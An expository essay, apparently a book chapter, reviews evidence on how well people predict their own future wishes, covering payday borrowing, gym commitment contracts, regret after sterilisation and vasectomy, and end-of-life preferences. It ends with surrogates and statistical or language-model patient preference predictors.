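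Payday borrowers in one study only slightly underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, and it typically costs $15 in interest for every $100 borrowed over two weeks. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,205 people taking out payday loans in Indiana. On average, borrowers thought there was a 70% chance that they would borrow again within eight weeks. In the group that received no reward for staying out of debt, 74% did. The researchers also asked 103 academics and other experts to predict the result. On average, these experts expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points.

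Allcott, Kim and colleagues then asked borrowers how much they valued a $100 reward for staying out of payday debt for the eight weeks. A borrower might think she has a 70% chance of borrowing without the reward and a 50% chance with it. If she has no present bias and doesn't mind risk, the reward is worth about $40 to her. That is less than the $50 she expects to receive, because earning the reward will sometimes mean going without a loan she would have wanted. Borrowers valued the reward at 30% more than this reasoning implies. They seem to have wanted help to avoid borrowing, and 54% said they would "very much" like extra motivation.

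The table sets out the estimates. The last column is (1 − *β̂*)/(1 − *β*), the share of their present bias that people foresee.

| Study | Behaviour | *β* | *β̂* | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | Transcription | 0.83 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 9 to 18% |
| Acland and Levy | Gym visits | 0.7 (illustration) | 0.9 | 33% |
| Carrera and colleagues | Gym visits | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
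| Allcott, Kim and colleagues | Payday loans | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.87 | Roughly 75 to 90% |

People's awareness of their own present bias clearly varies between activities, but exactly how much of it they foresee is less certain. A gym member may go less than she expected because her job became busier, and in a model that includes only self-control problems, this appears as naivety about present bias. Acland and Levy found signs of this when their participants' forecasts fell by about 0.7 of a visit per week between the start of the university term and a month later, even for periods equally far ahead. One explanation they suggest is that people had overestimated their free time. If such mistakes account for some of the gap between forecast and actual visits in the gym studies, present bias is weaker than the estimates imply, and people foresee more of it.

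The payday figures are averages, so borrowers who were too optimistic may have offset others who were too pessimistic. Allcott, Kim and colleagues rule out much of this by assuming that nobody overestimates their own present bias. They also show that a small error in *β̂* has only a small effect on behaviour when the cost of repaying a loan varies unpredictably, unlike in the cinema example, where the man knows every cost in advance.

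### Commitment devices

A commitment device, such as a savings account that blocks withdrawals until December, restricts or penalises some of a person's own later choices. In theory, a naive person has no use for one because she expects to do what she now plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore took the existence of these devices as evidence that some people are sophisticated, and many economists have treated demand for them as proof.

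Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least a set number of times in four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so it should appeal only to people who want to push themselves to go. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. The conditional payment also raised attendance, by about 3.5 visits among people whom the researchers assigned $80 for at least 12 visits.

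But Carrera and colleagues also offered $80 on condition that people went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34% accepted. About half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less, though nobody needs both contracts to overcome a lack of self-control. The researchers think many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth, or tended to say yes to offers. 95% of participants answered two numeracy questions correctly, so they were not unusually careless.

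Mistakes like these inflate demand when few people want a product. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 4.5% of people will choose it because they want it and 9.5% will choose it by mistake, for a total of 14%.

The researchers also told some participants how often they had been going to the gym, and that people in an earlier round had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered participants' forecasts and made them willing to pay more for incentives to exercise, as expected if they had become more aware of their present bias. But they also became less likely to accept a commitment contract, which may be because people who know they often skip the gym also know they might miss the target and lose $80. A 2024 reproduction by Brodeur checked the calculations and confirmed all the main results of Carrera and colleagues.

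Refusing a commitment is poor evidence of naivety, because a sophisticated person may want to keep her options open in case she falls ill or has to work late. People may also accept a commitment because they mispredict their own behavior. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and the penalties for breaking them. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. They may have known they needed a penalty but chosen one too small to keep them saving, as partly naive people would.

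The amount people will pay for an ordinary incentive is better evidence than whether they accept a yes-or-no offer that few people really want. People can err in either direction when deciding how much to pay, so their errors tend to cancel, while nearly all the errors about the yes-or-no offer add to demand.

### Learning from experience

The payday study suggests that people can learn to predict their own behavior. Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were right on average. Allcott, Kim and colleagues point out that payday borrowing involves high stakes, clear feedback and many chances to learn.

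The researchers did not follow novices as they gained experience, so novice and experienced borrowers may have differed from the start. Someone who borrows every fortnight can also forecast well by expecting to keep doing so, without having learned anything about self-control. Still, the finding fits an earlier study by Bertrand and Morse, in which telling borrowers about the fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing led them to borrow less.

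Gym members get feedback too, but make less use of it. In the first round of their experiment, Carrera and colleagues showed some participants a graph of their own visits over the previous 20 weeks, but this did not change their forecasts. In later rounds, they also asked people to work out their weekly average from the graph and told them that earlier participants had been too optimistic. This reduced the estimate of *β̂* from 0.86 to 0.78 and raised the share of present bias that people foresaw from 30% to 49%. Even then, participants expected to go more often than they did. Perhaps people blame a poor record on an unusually busy few months, which is harder to believe after hearing that others made the same mistake.

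Members of the health clubs that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied acted on their experience mainly when they had to make a decision. Monthly contracts renewed automatically, and the price per visit rose from about $17 in the first six months to over $22 in the next six as people went less often but kept paying. Annual contracts ended unless the member signed up again. Those who renewed went about six times a month, compared with 4.4 for the whole group in its first year, because many who seldom went had left.

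Commitment devices may also provide better evidence once people have experience with them. Carrera and colleagues describe a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which data-entry workers who showed signs of present bias were more likely to choose commitment contracts, but only after repeated experience with them. A data-entry worker can try a contract and then choose again, whereas the surgeon may find out how much she studies in the evenings only after she has accepted a training post that depends on it.

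## Regret after irreversible choices made young

A woman who has her fallopian tubes closed at 27 is unlikely ever to have the operation reversed. Researchers have asked thousands of women who had the operation whether they regret it. The women's answers are some of the best evidence on how people judge a lasting choice many years later.

### Four causes of regret

Suppose the woman wishes at 37 that she had not had the operation. She may have mispredicted her feelings, expecting lasting relief but feeling a pang whenever a friend has a baby. Her values may have changed, so that family now matters more to her than independence. Her circumstances may have changed, for example if her marriage has ended and her new partner wants a child. Or she may have made a sound choice that turned out badly, for example if she accepted a small risk of lasting pain and then developed it.

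If she knew about the risk of pain and allowed for it, her regret is not evidence that she forecast badly. Regret after meeting a new partner is harder to classify, because at 27 she could have known that many marriages end, though not whom she would love at 37. To count her regret as a forecasting error, a researcher would need to know how likely she thought regret was beforehand. A woman who expects a 20% chance of regret but has the operation because she badly wants to avoid another pregnancy may have judged well even if she later regrets it.

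A lack of regret is weak evidence that someone correctly predicted what she would want. People come to terms with bad events better than they expect, so a woman who made the choice at 27 may be content at 37 even if her prediction was wrong. Whether her later judgement should carry more weight than her earlier one is a separate question.

### Sterilisation

The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization followed 11,232 women who were sterilized between 1978 and 1987, at ages 18 to 44. Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues (1999), in *Poststerilization regret*, estimated that 20.3% of women sterilized at 30 or younger expressed regret in a follow-up interview within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of those sterilized later. Other differences between the two groups explained some of this gap, but after adjusting for them, Hillis and colleagues found that the younger women were still 1.9 times as likely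 to express regret.

About four in five of the younger women never told an interviewer that they regretted the operation, so it would have been right to predict that most of them would stay content. But a one-in-five chance of regret is high for something so hard to undo, and the chance depended heavily on how recently a woman had given birth. Among women who had the operation at 30 or younger, the chance of regret was 22.3% if their youngest child was less than a year old and 8.3% if the child was eight or older.

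Projection bias could explain part of this pattern. A woman exhausted by caring for a newborn may overestimate how long she will feel that another baby would be too much. But mothers of older children have also had longer to find out whether they want another, and some new mothers may have agreed to the operation because they were already in hospital. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

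The lowest rate, 6.3%, was among young women who had never given birth. This is evidence against the assumption that childless women are the most likely to change their minds, though those who obtained the operation may have been unusually determined. Other studies have had different results. *Requesting information about and obtaining reversal after tubal sterilization* (Schmidt, 2000) used the same group of women and found that the number of living children made no difference to whether they later asked about reversal.

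Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, found that childless women were much more likely than mothers to want a reversal. But childless women made up less than 1% of the 3,344 sterilised women surveyed from 2006 to 2019, or about 30 people if the weighted percentage is close to the unweighted one. The 2022–2023 survey had even fewer childless women, and the difference was not significant. None of these studies gives a reliable estimate for young childless women.

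### Regret depends on the question

Researchers who worked with the Collaborative Review measured regret in several ways. The short-term figures come from *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), an early analysis of 5,022 of the women.

| Measure | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Regretted the operation after one year | 2.0% |
| Regretted it after two years | 2.7% |
| Expressed regret in any interview within 14 years | About 13% |
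| Asked for information about reversal within 14 years | 14.3% |
| Had a reversal within 14 years | 1.1% |

A study that stopped after a year would have found very little regret. Some of the later increase, however, comes from women whose regret was temporary. The 14-year figure is cumulative, so it cannot fall over time, and it includes women who expressed regret once and were content again by the next interview.

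The comparison between younger and older women also depends on the measure. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age*, a systematic review of 19 articles, reports that women sterilized at 30 or younger were about twice as likely as older women to express regret, but 3.5 to 18 times as likely to ask about reversal. Schmidt found that 40.4% of women sterilized between 18 and 24 later asked about it. A woman of 28 who regrets the operation has years left to have a child, so she has more reason to ask than a woman of 43.

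More recent figures come from the National Survey of Family Growth, which interviews a representative sample of Americans of childbearing age. Chiang and colleagues report that in 2022–2023, 21.3% of sterilised women said they would "definitely" or "probably" want a reversal, and 13.5% said "definitely". Only 0.1% of the women who wanted a reversal had undergone one.

The survey's question about reversal is hypothetical. In 2002, according to NEJM Clinician, interviewers asked women whether they would want a reversal if it could be done safely, and about 24% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes". The assumption of safety removes one of the main reasons to refuse. A woman may say yes because she would like to have the option again, without wanting a baby or thinking that she chose wrongly. She can also want a child without wanting more surgery. In the 1982 survey, GLOWM's *Sterilization*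 reports, 26% of sterilised women wanted more children but only 10% wanted a reversal.

Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, used a stricter definition of regret. Among 1,549 women interviewed between 2015 and 2019, they counted only those who definitely wanted a reversal or had already had one. By this measure, 12.6% of women sterilized between the ages of 21 and 30 regretted it, compared with 6.7% of those sterilized later. The gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for other differences, and the only statistically significant predictor left was age at the interview, with older women expressing less regret.

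Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that after similar adjustments, women who had the operation at 30 or younger still had twice the odds of wanting a reversal as women who had it later. They used more years of the survey and counted women who answered "probably" as wanting a reversal, so both results may be right.

The effects of a woman's age at the operation, her age at the interview and the years between them are hard to separate, because any two of these determine the third. If two women are both 45, and one had the operation at 25 and the other at 40, the first was younger when she chose but has also had 15 more years to come to terms with her choice. Older women may also express less regret because they could no longer expect to have a baby. Only repeated interviews with the same women can show whether regret fades. A cumulative rate can't show this, because it still counts women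 who have stopped regretting the operation.

### Why women change their minds

*Young age a factor in sterilization regret* reports that among younger women in the Collaborative Review, the most common reason for regretting sterilization was that they now wanted a different number of children. A new relationship often explains this apparent change of preference. *Sterilization, Infecundity, and Reproductive Autonomy in Rural, Suburban, and Urban America* links the wish for reversal to events that women generally can't foresee, such as the end of one relationship and the start of another. Eeckhaut and Sweeney (2018), in *Understanding Sterilization Regret in the United States*, found more regret among women living with a partner than among those who were married or single.

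In a Canadian survey by Rodowa, Waddington and Pudwell, which the gynaecologist Rebecca Allen summarises, 15.9% of 844 respondents regretted having had the operation. Those who had since started a new relationship tended to have more regret. Only 10.4% of respondents wanted children or more children, so even if all of them regretted the operation, about a third of those with regrets had some other reason. The researchers recruited people through social media, which may have attracted those with strong feelings in either direction, so the 15.9% figure is less reliable than the gap between it and the 10.4%.

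Regret was also greater when a partner or a doctor had mainly made the decision. This regret does not fit any of the four causes, because the woman may have known what she would want and given way to someone else. Chiang and colleagues point to a history of forced sterilisation of Black, Latina and Indigenous women in the United States, and to poor information. In one study they describe, 34% of people who had read the mandatory federal consent form still believed that the operation was reversible, so they were not predicting how they would feel about a permanent one.

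### Vasectomy

Men give similar answers, and their rates of regret vary just as widely. Galano, Tillou and colleagues (2026), in *A few minutes of surgery for a lifetime of regret?*, telephoned 274 men a median of 38 months after their vasectomies at a French hospital. Six (2.2%) regretted the operation. Four of the six had changed partner, one had lasting pain, and one had reconsidered whether he wanted children. Their regret began between two weeks and 39 months after the operation.

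A reversal is not always a sign of regret. A seventh man had his vasectomy reversed because he wanted another child, but he did not regret the vasectomy and planned to have a second one afterwards.

In this study too, regret was more common when the man's partner had first raised the idea. Four of these 65 men regretted the operation, compared with two of the other 209. With so few regrets, a difference of one or two men would noticeably change these rates. Regret was also rarer here than in other studies, which more often find it in 6 to 7% of men. Galano and colleagues suggest that French rules screen out men who are unsure by requiring at least four months between the first consultation and the operation.

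*Vasectomy demographics and postvasectomy desire for future children* gives a much higher figure for the United States, where 19.6% of men who had had a vasectomy said they wanted children in the future, though only 2.0% had had it reversed. A man may want a child now and still be glad that he avoided having one earlier, so wanting a child does not necessarily mean he regrets the vasectomy.

In a study summarised in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Tips from Other Journals*, 6.1% of women whose husbands had a vasectomy expressed regret within five years. Fewer acted on that regret. Of all the wives, 2.0% asked their husbands to have the vasectomy reversed, 1.4% had husbands who asked a doctor about a reversal, and 0.4% had husbands who had the reversal. Regret was about as common, at 7.0%, among women who had a sterilisation operation themselves, which suggests that the women's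 regret had more to do with the end of childbearing than with which partner had the operation. The Guttmacher Institute notes that nearly all the women in both groups already had a child, so the figures provide little evidence about childless couples.

None of the 13 childless men in the French study regretted his vasectomy, but with so few men the true rate of regret could be as high as 25%. A larger American study, described in the Cleveland Clinic's *Study finds that childless men who received a vasectomy are unlikely to change their minds in the future*, identified 68 childless men in the records of 1,656 patients. It checked whether they later sought advice on restoring their fertility, which would miss anyone who regretted the operation privately. These men were 39 on average, so we can infer little from them about a childless man of 22.

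### Regretting a refusal

These studies covered only people who had the operation, not the young childless people whom doctors turned away. Doctors may question childless patients more closely than parents. Leaving out the people who were refused makes doctors' caution look better than it may be, because their outcomes never enter the regret statistics.

Suppose 100 women aged 27 ask for sterilisation, and 20 of them would later regret it. A doctor who refuses them all prevents 20 cases of regret. But if more than 20 of the other 80 come to regret being refused, the refusals cause more regret than they prevent. Comparing the two requires data on regret among women who were refused as well as among women who were sterilised.

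The two regrets are also not equally serious. A woman whose doctor refuses to sterilise her can ask again at 32, and in the meantime use an intrauterine device or an implant, which Allen describes as equally effective. Someone who regrets sterilisation may be able to have a child through in vitro fertilisation, though it is expensive and may fail. If a woman who was refused has a child she did not want, she can't undo that either.

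Regretted parenthood therefore belongs in the comparison, but it is difficult to measure. A mother may interpret "Do you regret having children?" as asking whether she loves her children. She might answer no, but also say that she would not become a parent if she could live her life again. Parents may also be ashamed to admit regret, whereas a woman who regrets sterilisation can say so without appearing to reject anyone.

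### Tattoos and gender transition

Tattoos are easier to reverse than sterilisation, but removing one takes money and several painful sessions, so counting removals would miss people who regret a tattoo but keep it. As with sterilisation, surveys of tattoo regret have trouble separating the effect of age at the time of the choice from the effect of the years since. Among 40-year-olds, people tattooed at 18 have had the tattoo for 22 years, and people tattooed at 35 for only five. If people regret the early tattoos more, the cause may be poor judgement at 18 or the longer time for tastes, partners and fashions to change.

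People disagree fiercely about how often patients regret medical gender transition begun in adolescence, partly because they disagree about what to measure. Some studies count how many patients stop taking hormones. But patients may stop because of side effects, cost or family pressure without regretting the treatment, and others may regret it and continue. Defenders of the treatment point to studies that found little regret. Critics reply that many of these studies followed patients for only a few years and lost contact with some, and that patients who regret treatment may be the least likely to return to the clinic.

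In the Collaborative Review, regret over sterilisation was rare after one year and much more common over 14 years, which lends some support to the worry about short follow-up. This doesn't show that regret over transition would grow in the same way. Much of the regret over sterilisation came from a new wish for children, which could also affect people whose treatment reduced their fertility, but people can regret transition for other reasons too. Waiting also has lasting effects, because puberty continues to change the body. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask people who did not receive treatment whether they regret going without it, and follow both groups for the same length of time.

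### Final choices and changeable ones

Keeping one's options open can make people less satisfied with what they choose, although it seems sensible if people often change their minds. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found this effect in *Decisions and Revisions*, and also found that people don't expect it.

In their first experiment, they taught Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student printed two favourites and gave one up. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, and others had to make a final choice. Students asked to predict their feelings thought being able to swap would make no difference. But those who had made a final choice came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than those who could still swap did, although only one student asked for a swap.

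The students in this experiment knew before choosing whether they could change their minds, so those making a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster within the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange their poster had moved it up their rankings by an average of 0.71 of a place, while those who could had moved it down by 0.07. Other students predicted how they would rank the posters, and again did not expect the chance to exchange to matter.

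In the last experiment, 89 students read about the poster study and said which version they would rather take part in. Of these, 66.3% chose the version that allowed an exchange, in which students had ended up less satisfied.

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of an outcome once they know they are stuck with it, but keep looking for faults while they can still change it. People overlook this same process of coming to terms with events when they predict how they will feel after a rejection.

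The early evidence for the effect on satisfaction was weak. The poster study compared 14 students whose choice was final with 15 who could exchange their poster, and the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.05). Later studies have mostly found the same effect. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, calls the earlier findings unequivocal. In *Keeping one's options open*, Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster found that people felt more regret after a reversible decision, and that the open decision seemed to take up some of their working memory.

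"Unequivocal" is too strong, though. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes how Rebecca Shiner repeated the poster procedure in 2015 and divided students by how they make decisions. Those who settle for a good enough option were more satisfied with a final choice, as in the original study, but those who search for the best possible option were more satisfied when they could exchange the poster. If that holds up, the average effect depends on how many of each kind of person a study recruits.

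Li, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, tested the effect with 130 students in Shanghai, who chose the best of three candidates for a job. Satisfaction fell sharply among students who could still change their decision, though only three did. But just before the final rating, all the students answered questions about how much better things would have been if they had picked someone else, and whether they would regret not changing their decision. Those questions could easily have unsettled the students who could still change their minds, which may be why the effect was so large.

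These later studies support the general idea, but none is a large, preregistered repeat of the original experiments. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their analysis plan in advance so that they can't choose their analysis after seeing the results.

Choosing a poster or a job candidate is also very different from choosing to be sterilised. The students chose between options they liked about equally, and even the worse poster would have done them no harm. Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that being able to change one's mind may be well worth it when people know little about an option and could make a dreadful mistake, as with a job or a marriage. They mention one higher-stakes example, from the psychologist David Myers. He noted that satisfaction with marriage in America had fallen over 25 years in which divorce became more acceptable, although more divorces should have raised the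 average by ending the unhappiest marriages. Myers suggested that couples who can leave may be less inclined to make the best of their marriages. Much else changed in those years, so the decline may have other causes.

The experiments suggest that a woman deciding at 27 would adjust to a permanent choice better than she imagines, but that is not a reason to make the choice permanent. A woman who uses a contraceptive implant for ten years may wonder about having a baby more often than one who was sterilized, but she can have the implant removed if she decides at 37 that she wants a baby.

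## Predicting what one will want when ill or dying

An advance directive is a document in which people set out what should happen if they become too ill to make medical decisions. In one kind, a living will, they accept or refuse particular treatments, such as resuscitation or a ventilator. In another, they name a proxy to decide for them. A living will is a forecast of what its writer will want. She can revise it as often as she likes until she loses the capacity to decide, at which point she can no longer change it and doctors begin to follow it.

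Dutch law requires doctors to respect an advance directive, though they may still judge a treatment futile (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*). Only 7% of Dutch people have one. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments, existing directives often do not cover the situation that arises.

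Suppose a healthy woman of 60 writes that she would refuse a ventilator if she could no longer wash or feed herself. She is predicting what that life would be like and whether she would still want to live it. Even if she predicted both perfectly, whether her earlier self has the right to bind her later self would remain a moral question.

### How stable are treatment preferences?

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked the same people about end-of-life care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally had more stable preferences than older people without a serious illness. Preferences were also generally more stable among people who had already taken part in advance care planning (discussing and recording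 their wishes for future care). Refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. The nine studies that examined whether preferences changed when people's health changed showed no consistent pattern.

A more recent review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems to contradict this. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their preferences or broader goals. The reviewers concluded that clinicians should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than rely on wishes recorded in advance.

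Part of the disagreement comes from how changes are counted. Murali and colleagues counted patients as unstable if they changed their answer even once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Each extra interview also gives patients another chance to change their answer. Among the better studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who did so.

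Random variation in patients' answers could produce such a rise on its own. If a patient with a settled view gave the opposite answer 10% of the time, the chance that her answers would differ at least once would be 18% over two interviews and 52% over seven, the most interviews in any of the studies. The newer review therefore shows that a single answer, which is all a directive usually records, may be a poor guide to what the same patient would say a month later, but it doesn't show that half of seriously ill patients change their minds for good.

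It is less clear whether preferences change more over longer intervals. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues interviewed 104 patients whose oncologists expected them to live six months at most. After one month 81% had the same preference, and over a follow-up of up to three months 68% did. Yet in *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, a study of 85 older people in Spain, 86% had not changed their preferences after a year and a half. Those who became more ill or lost a relative were more likely to change theirs. The cancer patients' preferences may have been less stable because more happened to them in three months than to the older people in eighteen.

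Some wishes are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important six aims were to them. At least 80% gave stable answers about comfort, independence, quality of life, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital. Only 61% gave stable answers about extending life, the aim that decisions about ventilators and resuscitation depend on.

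Temporary states explain some of the changes in people's treatment preferences. New University's *Study Challenges Validity of End-of-Life Treatment Decisions* (2008) describes work by the psychologist Peter Ditto, who found that people wanted less life-sustaining treatment soon after a hospital stay, but that their desire for it later recovered. This looks like projection bias, with patients' misery in hospital affecting their judgement about a future illness. An advance directive signed in the week of discharge would record that temporary drop. Misunderstanding one's prognosis also plays a part. Murali and colleagues describe a heart failure study in which patients with an inaccurate idea of their prognosis were more likely to shift towards wanting aggressive care.

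### Do people notice that they have changed?

The most reassuring figures come from van Wijmen and colleagues, who followed 5,726 owners of Dutch directives for up to six years. Every eighteen months, the researchers asked those who had been through an illness, bereavement or other major event whether their views about the end of life had changed. Each time, about 97 or 98% said their views were the same or had grown stronger, and fewer than 2% said their views had changed.

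The participants had joined associations that promote directives, so they probably held firmer views than most people. A bigger problem is that the question could only detect changes people were aware of. To test that awareness, Stefanie Sharman, Elizabeth Loftus, Ditto and others asked 401 older adults about their preferences for life-sustaining treatment. A year later, they asked the same people what they wanted now and what they had said before. In about three-quarters of the cases where a preference had changed, participants wrongly remembered having always held the new one. The people who might have to decide for them made the same mistake even more often.

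People can revise a directive whenever they change their minds, but this safeguard is less effective when they don't notice the change. Someone who now wants resuscitation and thinks she always did has no reason to look at the form on which she refused it. Asking her the original questions again, without showing her the old answers, would be a better check than asking whether anything has changed.

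### Imagining life with a disability

Many people refuse treatment in their advance directives because they expect that life afterwards would not be worth living. Healthy people tend to rate life with an illness or disability lower than the people living it do. *Whose quality of life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) cites ratings on a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health). The public rated life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. Life with a colostomy, in which waste passes through an opening in the abdomen into a bag, was rated at 0.80 by people without one and 0.92 by people with one.

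One way to obtain such ratings is to ask people how much of their life they would give up to be healthy. A rating of 0.39 would then mean that ten years on dialysis are worth 3.9 healthy years. The gap between the groups could therefore determine whether a person thinks a treatment is worth having.

The impact bias would explain the gap if patients feel better than healthy people imagine. Riis, Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people recorded their mood several times a day on handheld computers. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups, although the healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as the healthy group predicted.

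Sceptics reply that patients may use the scale differently. A patient who spends three mornings a week among sicker people may call his health "good" and mean something less than a healthy person would. Ubel's research supports both sides. In one study, people's ratings of their own health depended on whether the top of the scale meant perfect health for a 20-year-old or for someone their own age, so standards do shift. But when he and others compared lung patients with healthy people, differences in scale use did not seem to explain the gap in reported well-being. Asking patients how many years of life they would give up for better health also avoids vague words such as "good", though they may refuse the trade because they fear dying sooner.

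Inexperience doesn't fully explain why people who have never had a condition judge it to be worse than current patients do. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues found that former patients whose colostomies had been reversed would give up far more of their lives to avoid having one than current patients would. Their answers were close to those of people who had never had a colostomy. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or current patients may be making the best of something they can't change.

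The strongest evidence against full adaptation comes from studies that measured people's life satisfaction before and after they became disabled. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. If they had also lowered their standards, the true loss would be larger than the drop in their ratings. Using the same British panel, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) estimated that people recover about 30 to 50% of the loss, so the two studies disagree about how much people adapt.

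These findings can fit with those on dialysis, because mood from hour to hour may hold up while people judge their lives as a whole to be worse, and because dialysis is a different burden from losing the use of one's legs. The healthy woman of 60 would be right to expect a lasting loss from severe disability, but that doesn't mean she would rather be dead. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports a study in which between a quarter and a third of older adults who had rated a condition as worse than death later rated it as better than death. These reversals became more common as the time between interviews grew.

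### What relatives know

If there is no living will, relatives or legal representatives usually have to work out what the patient would have wanted (TUM, *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, 2025). Ethicists call this substituted judgment. To test it, researchers give a patient and a relative the same imaginary cases, ask the relative to answer as the patient would, and count how often their answers match.

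*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 such studies, found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had talked to them about treatment. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review limited to scenarios involving cognitive impairment, found a median agreement of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question is right 50% of the time, and always guessing the most common answer does better when most patients want the same thing.

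People's confidence that they know their partner's wishes is only a rough guide to whether they do. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over, those who believed they knew what their partner wanted were wrong 7% of the time about the importance of living without pain, and 42% of the time about choosing where to die. Knowing someone well seems to help least with the wishes that vary most from person to person.

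*Stability and change in patient preferences and spouse substituted judgments* asked dialysis patients and their spouses, twice, a year apart, in which conditions the patient would want to continue dialysis. Spouses' answers agreed poorly with patients', and patients' first answers were the strongest predictor of their later ones. However, these patients already knew what dialysis was like, unlike healthy people writing directives.

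### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

Surrogates' errors led Shalowitz, Annette Rid, David Wendler and others to look for a statistical alternative. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) reports that even a crude rule was as accurate as surrogates. The rule predicted that people would want treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it.

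Rid and Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. The researchers would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which wishes. Doctors would enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and get a probability that she would want, say, resuscitation.

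Georg Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning version, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of information found in health records, and a third used details of personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation, because if 60% did, a program that always answered yes would be right 60% of the time.

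*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed a more ambitious design: fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further) on text by or about a single patient, such as emails, health records and interviews. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give an example in which such a model might predict that a patient named John would refuse life support, and cite an email he wrote in 1990 after a friend's father had a stroke. The family could then judge how much weight to give such an old email.

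Nobody has yet completed and formally tested this design, but researchers have tried simpler ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 a sample of a synthetic patient's choices between two treatments and had it predict 20 others. It was right about 70% of the time after 28 examples, but only 53% after five, barely better than chance. The 50 synthetic patients were generated from real answers by people who had had cancer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do better.

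In *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues had three experts rate a model's treatment advice for simulated patients. The advice scored 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's recorded values. This shows that a model can apply values someone has written down, but the study didn't test whether real patients would have agreed with the advice.

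| Predictor | What researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier answers | The same person's later answers | Over 70% stable in 17 of 24 studies |
| Relatives and other surrogates | The person's answers at the time | 68% correct |
| Swiss statistical models | The person's answers at the time | Up to 70.6% correct |
| GPT-4 | Other choices by the same synthetic patient | About 70% correct |

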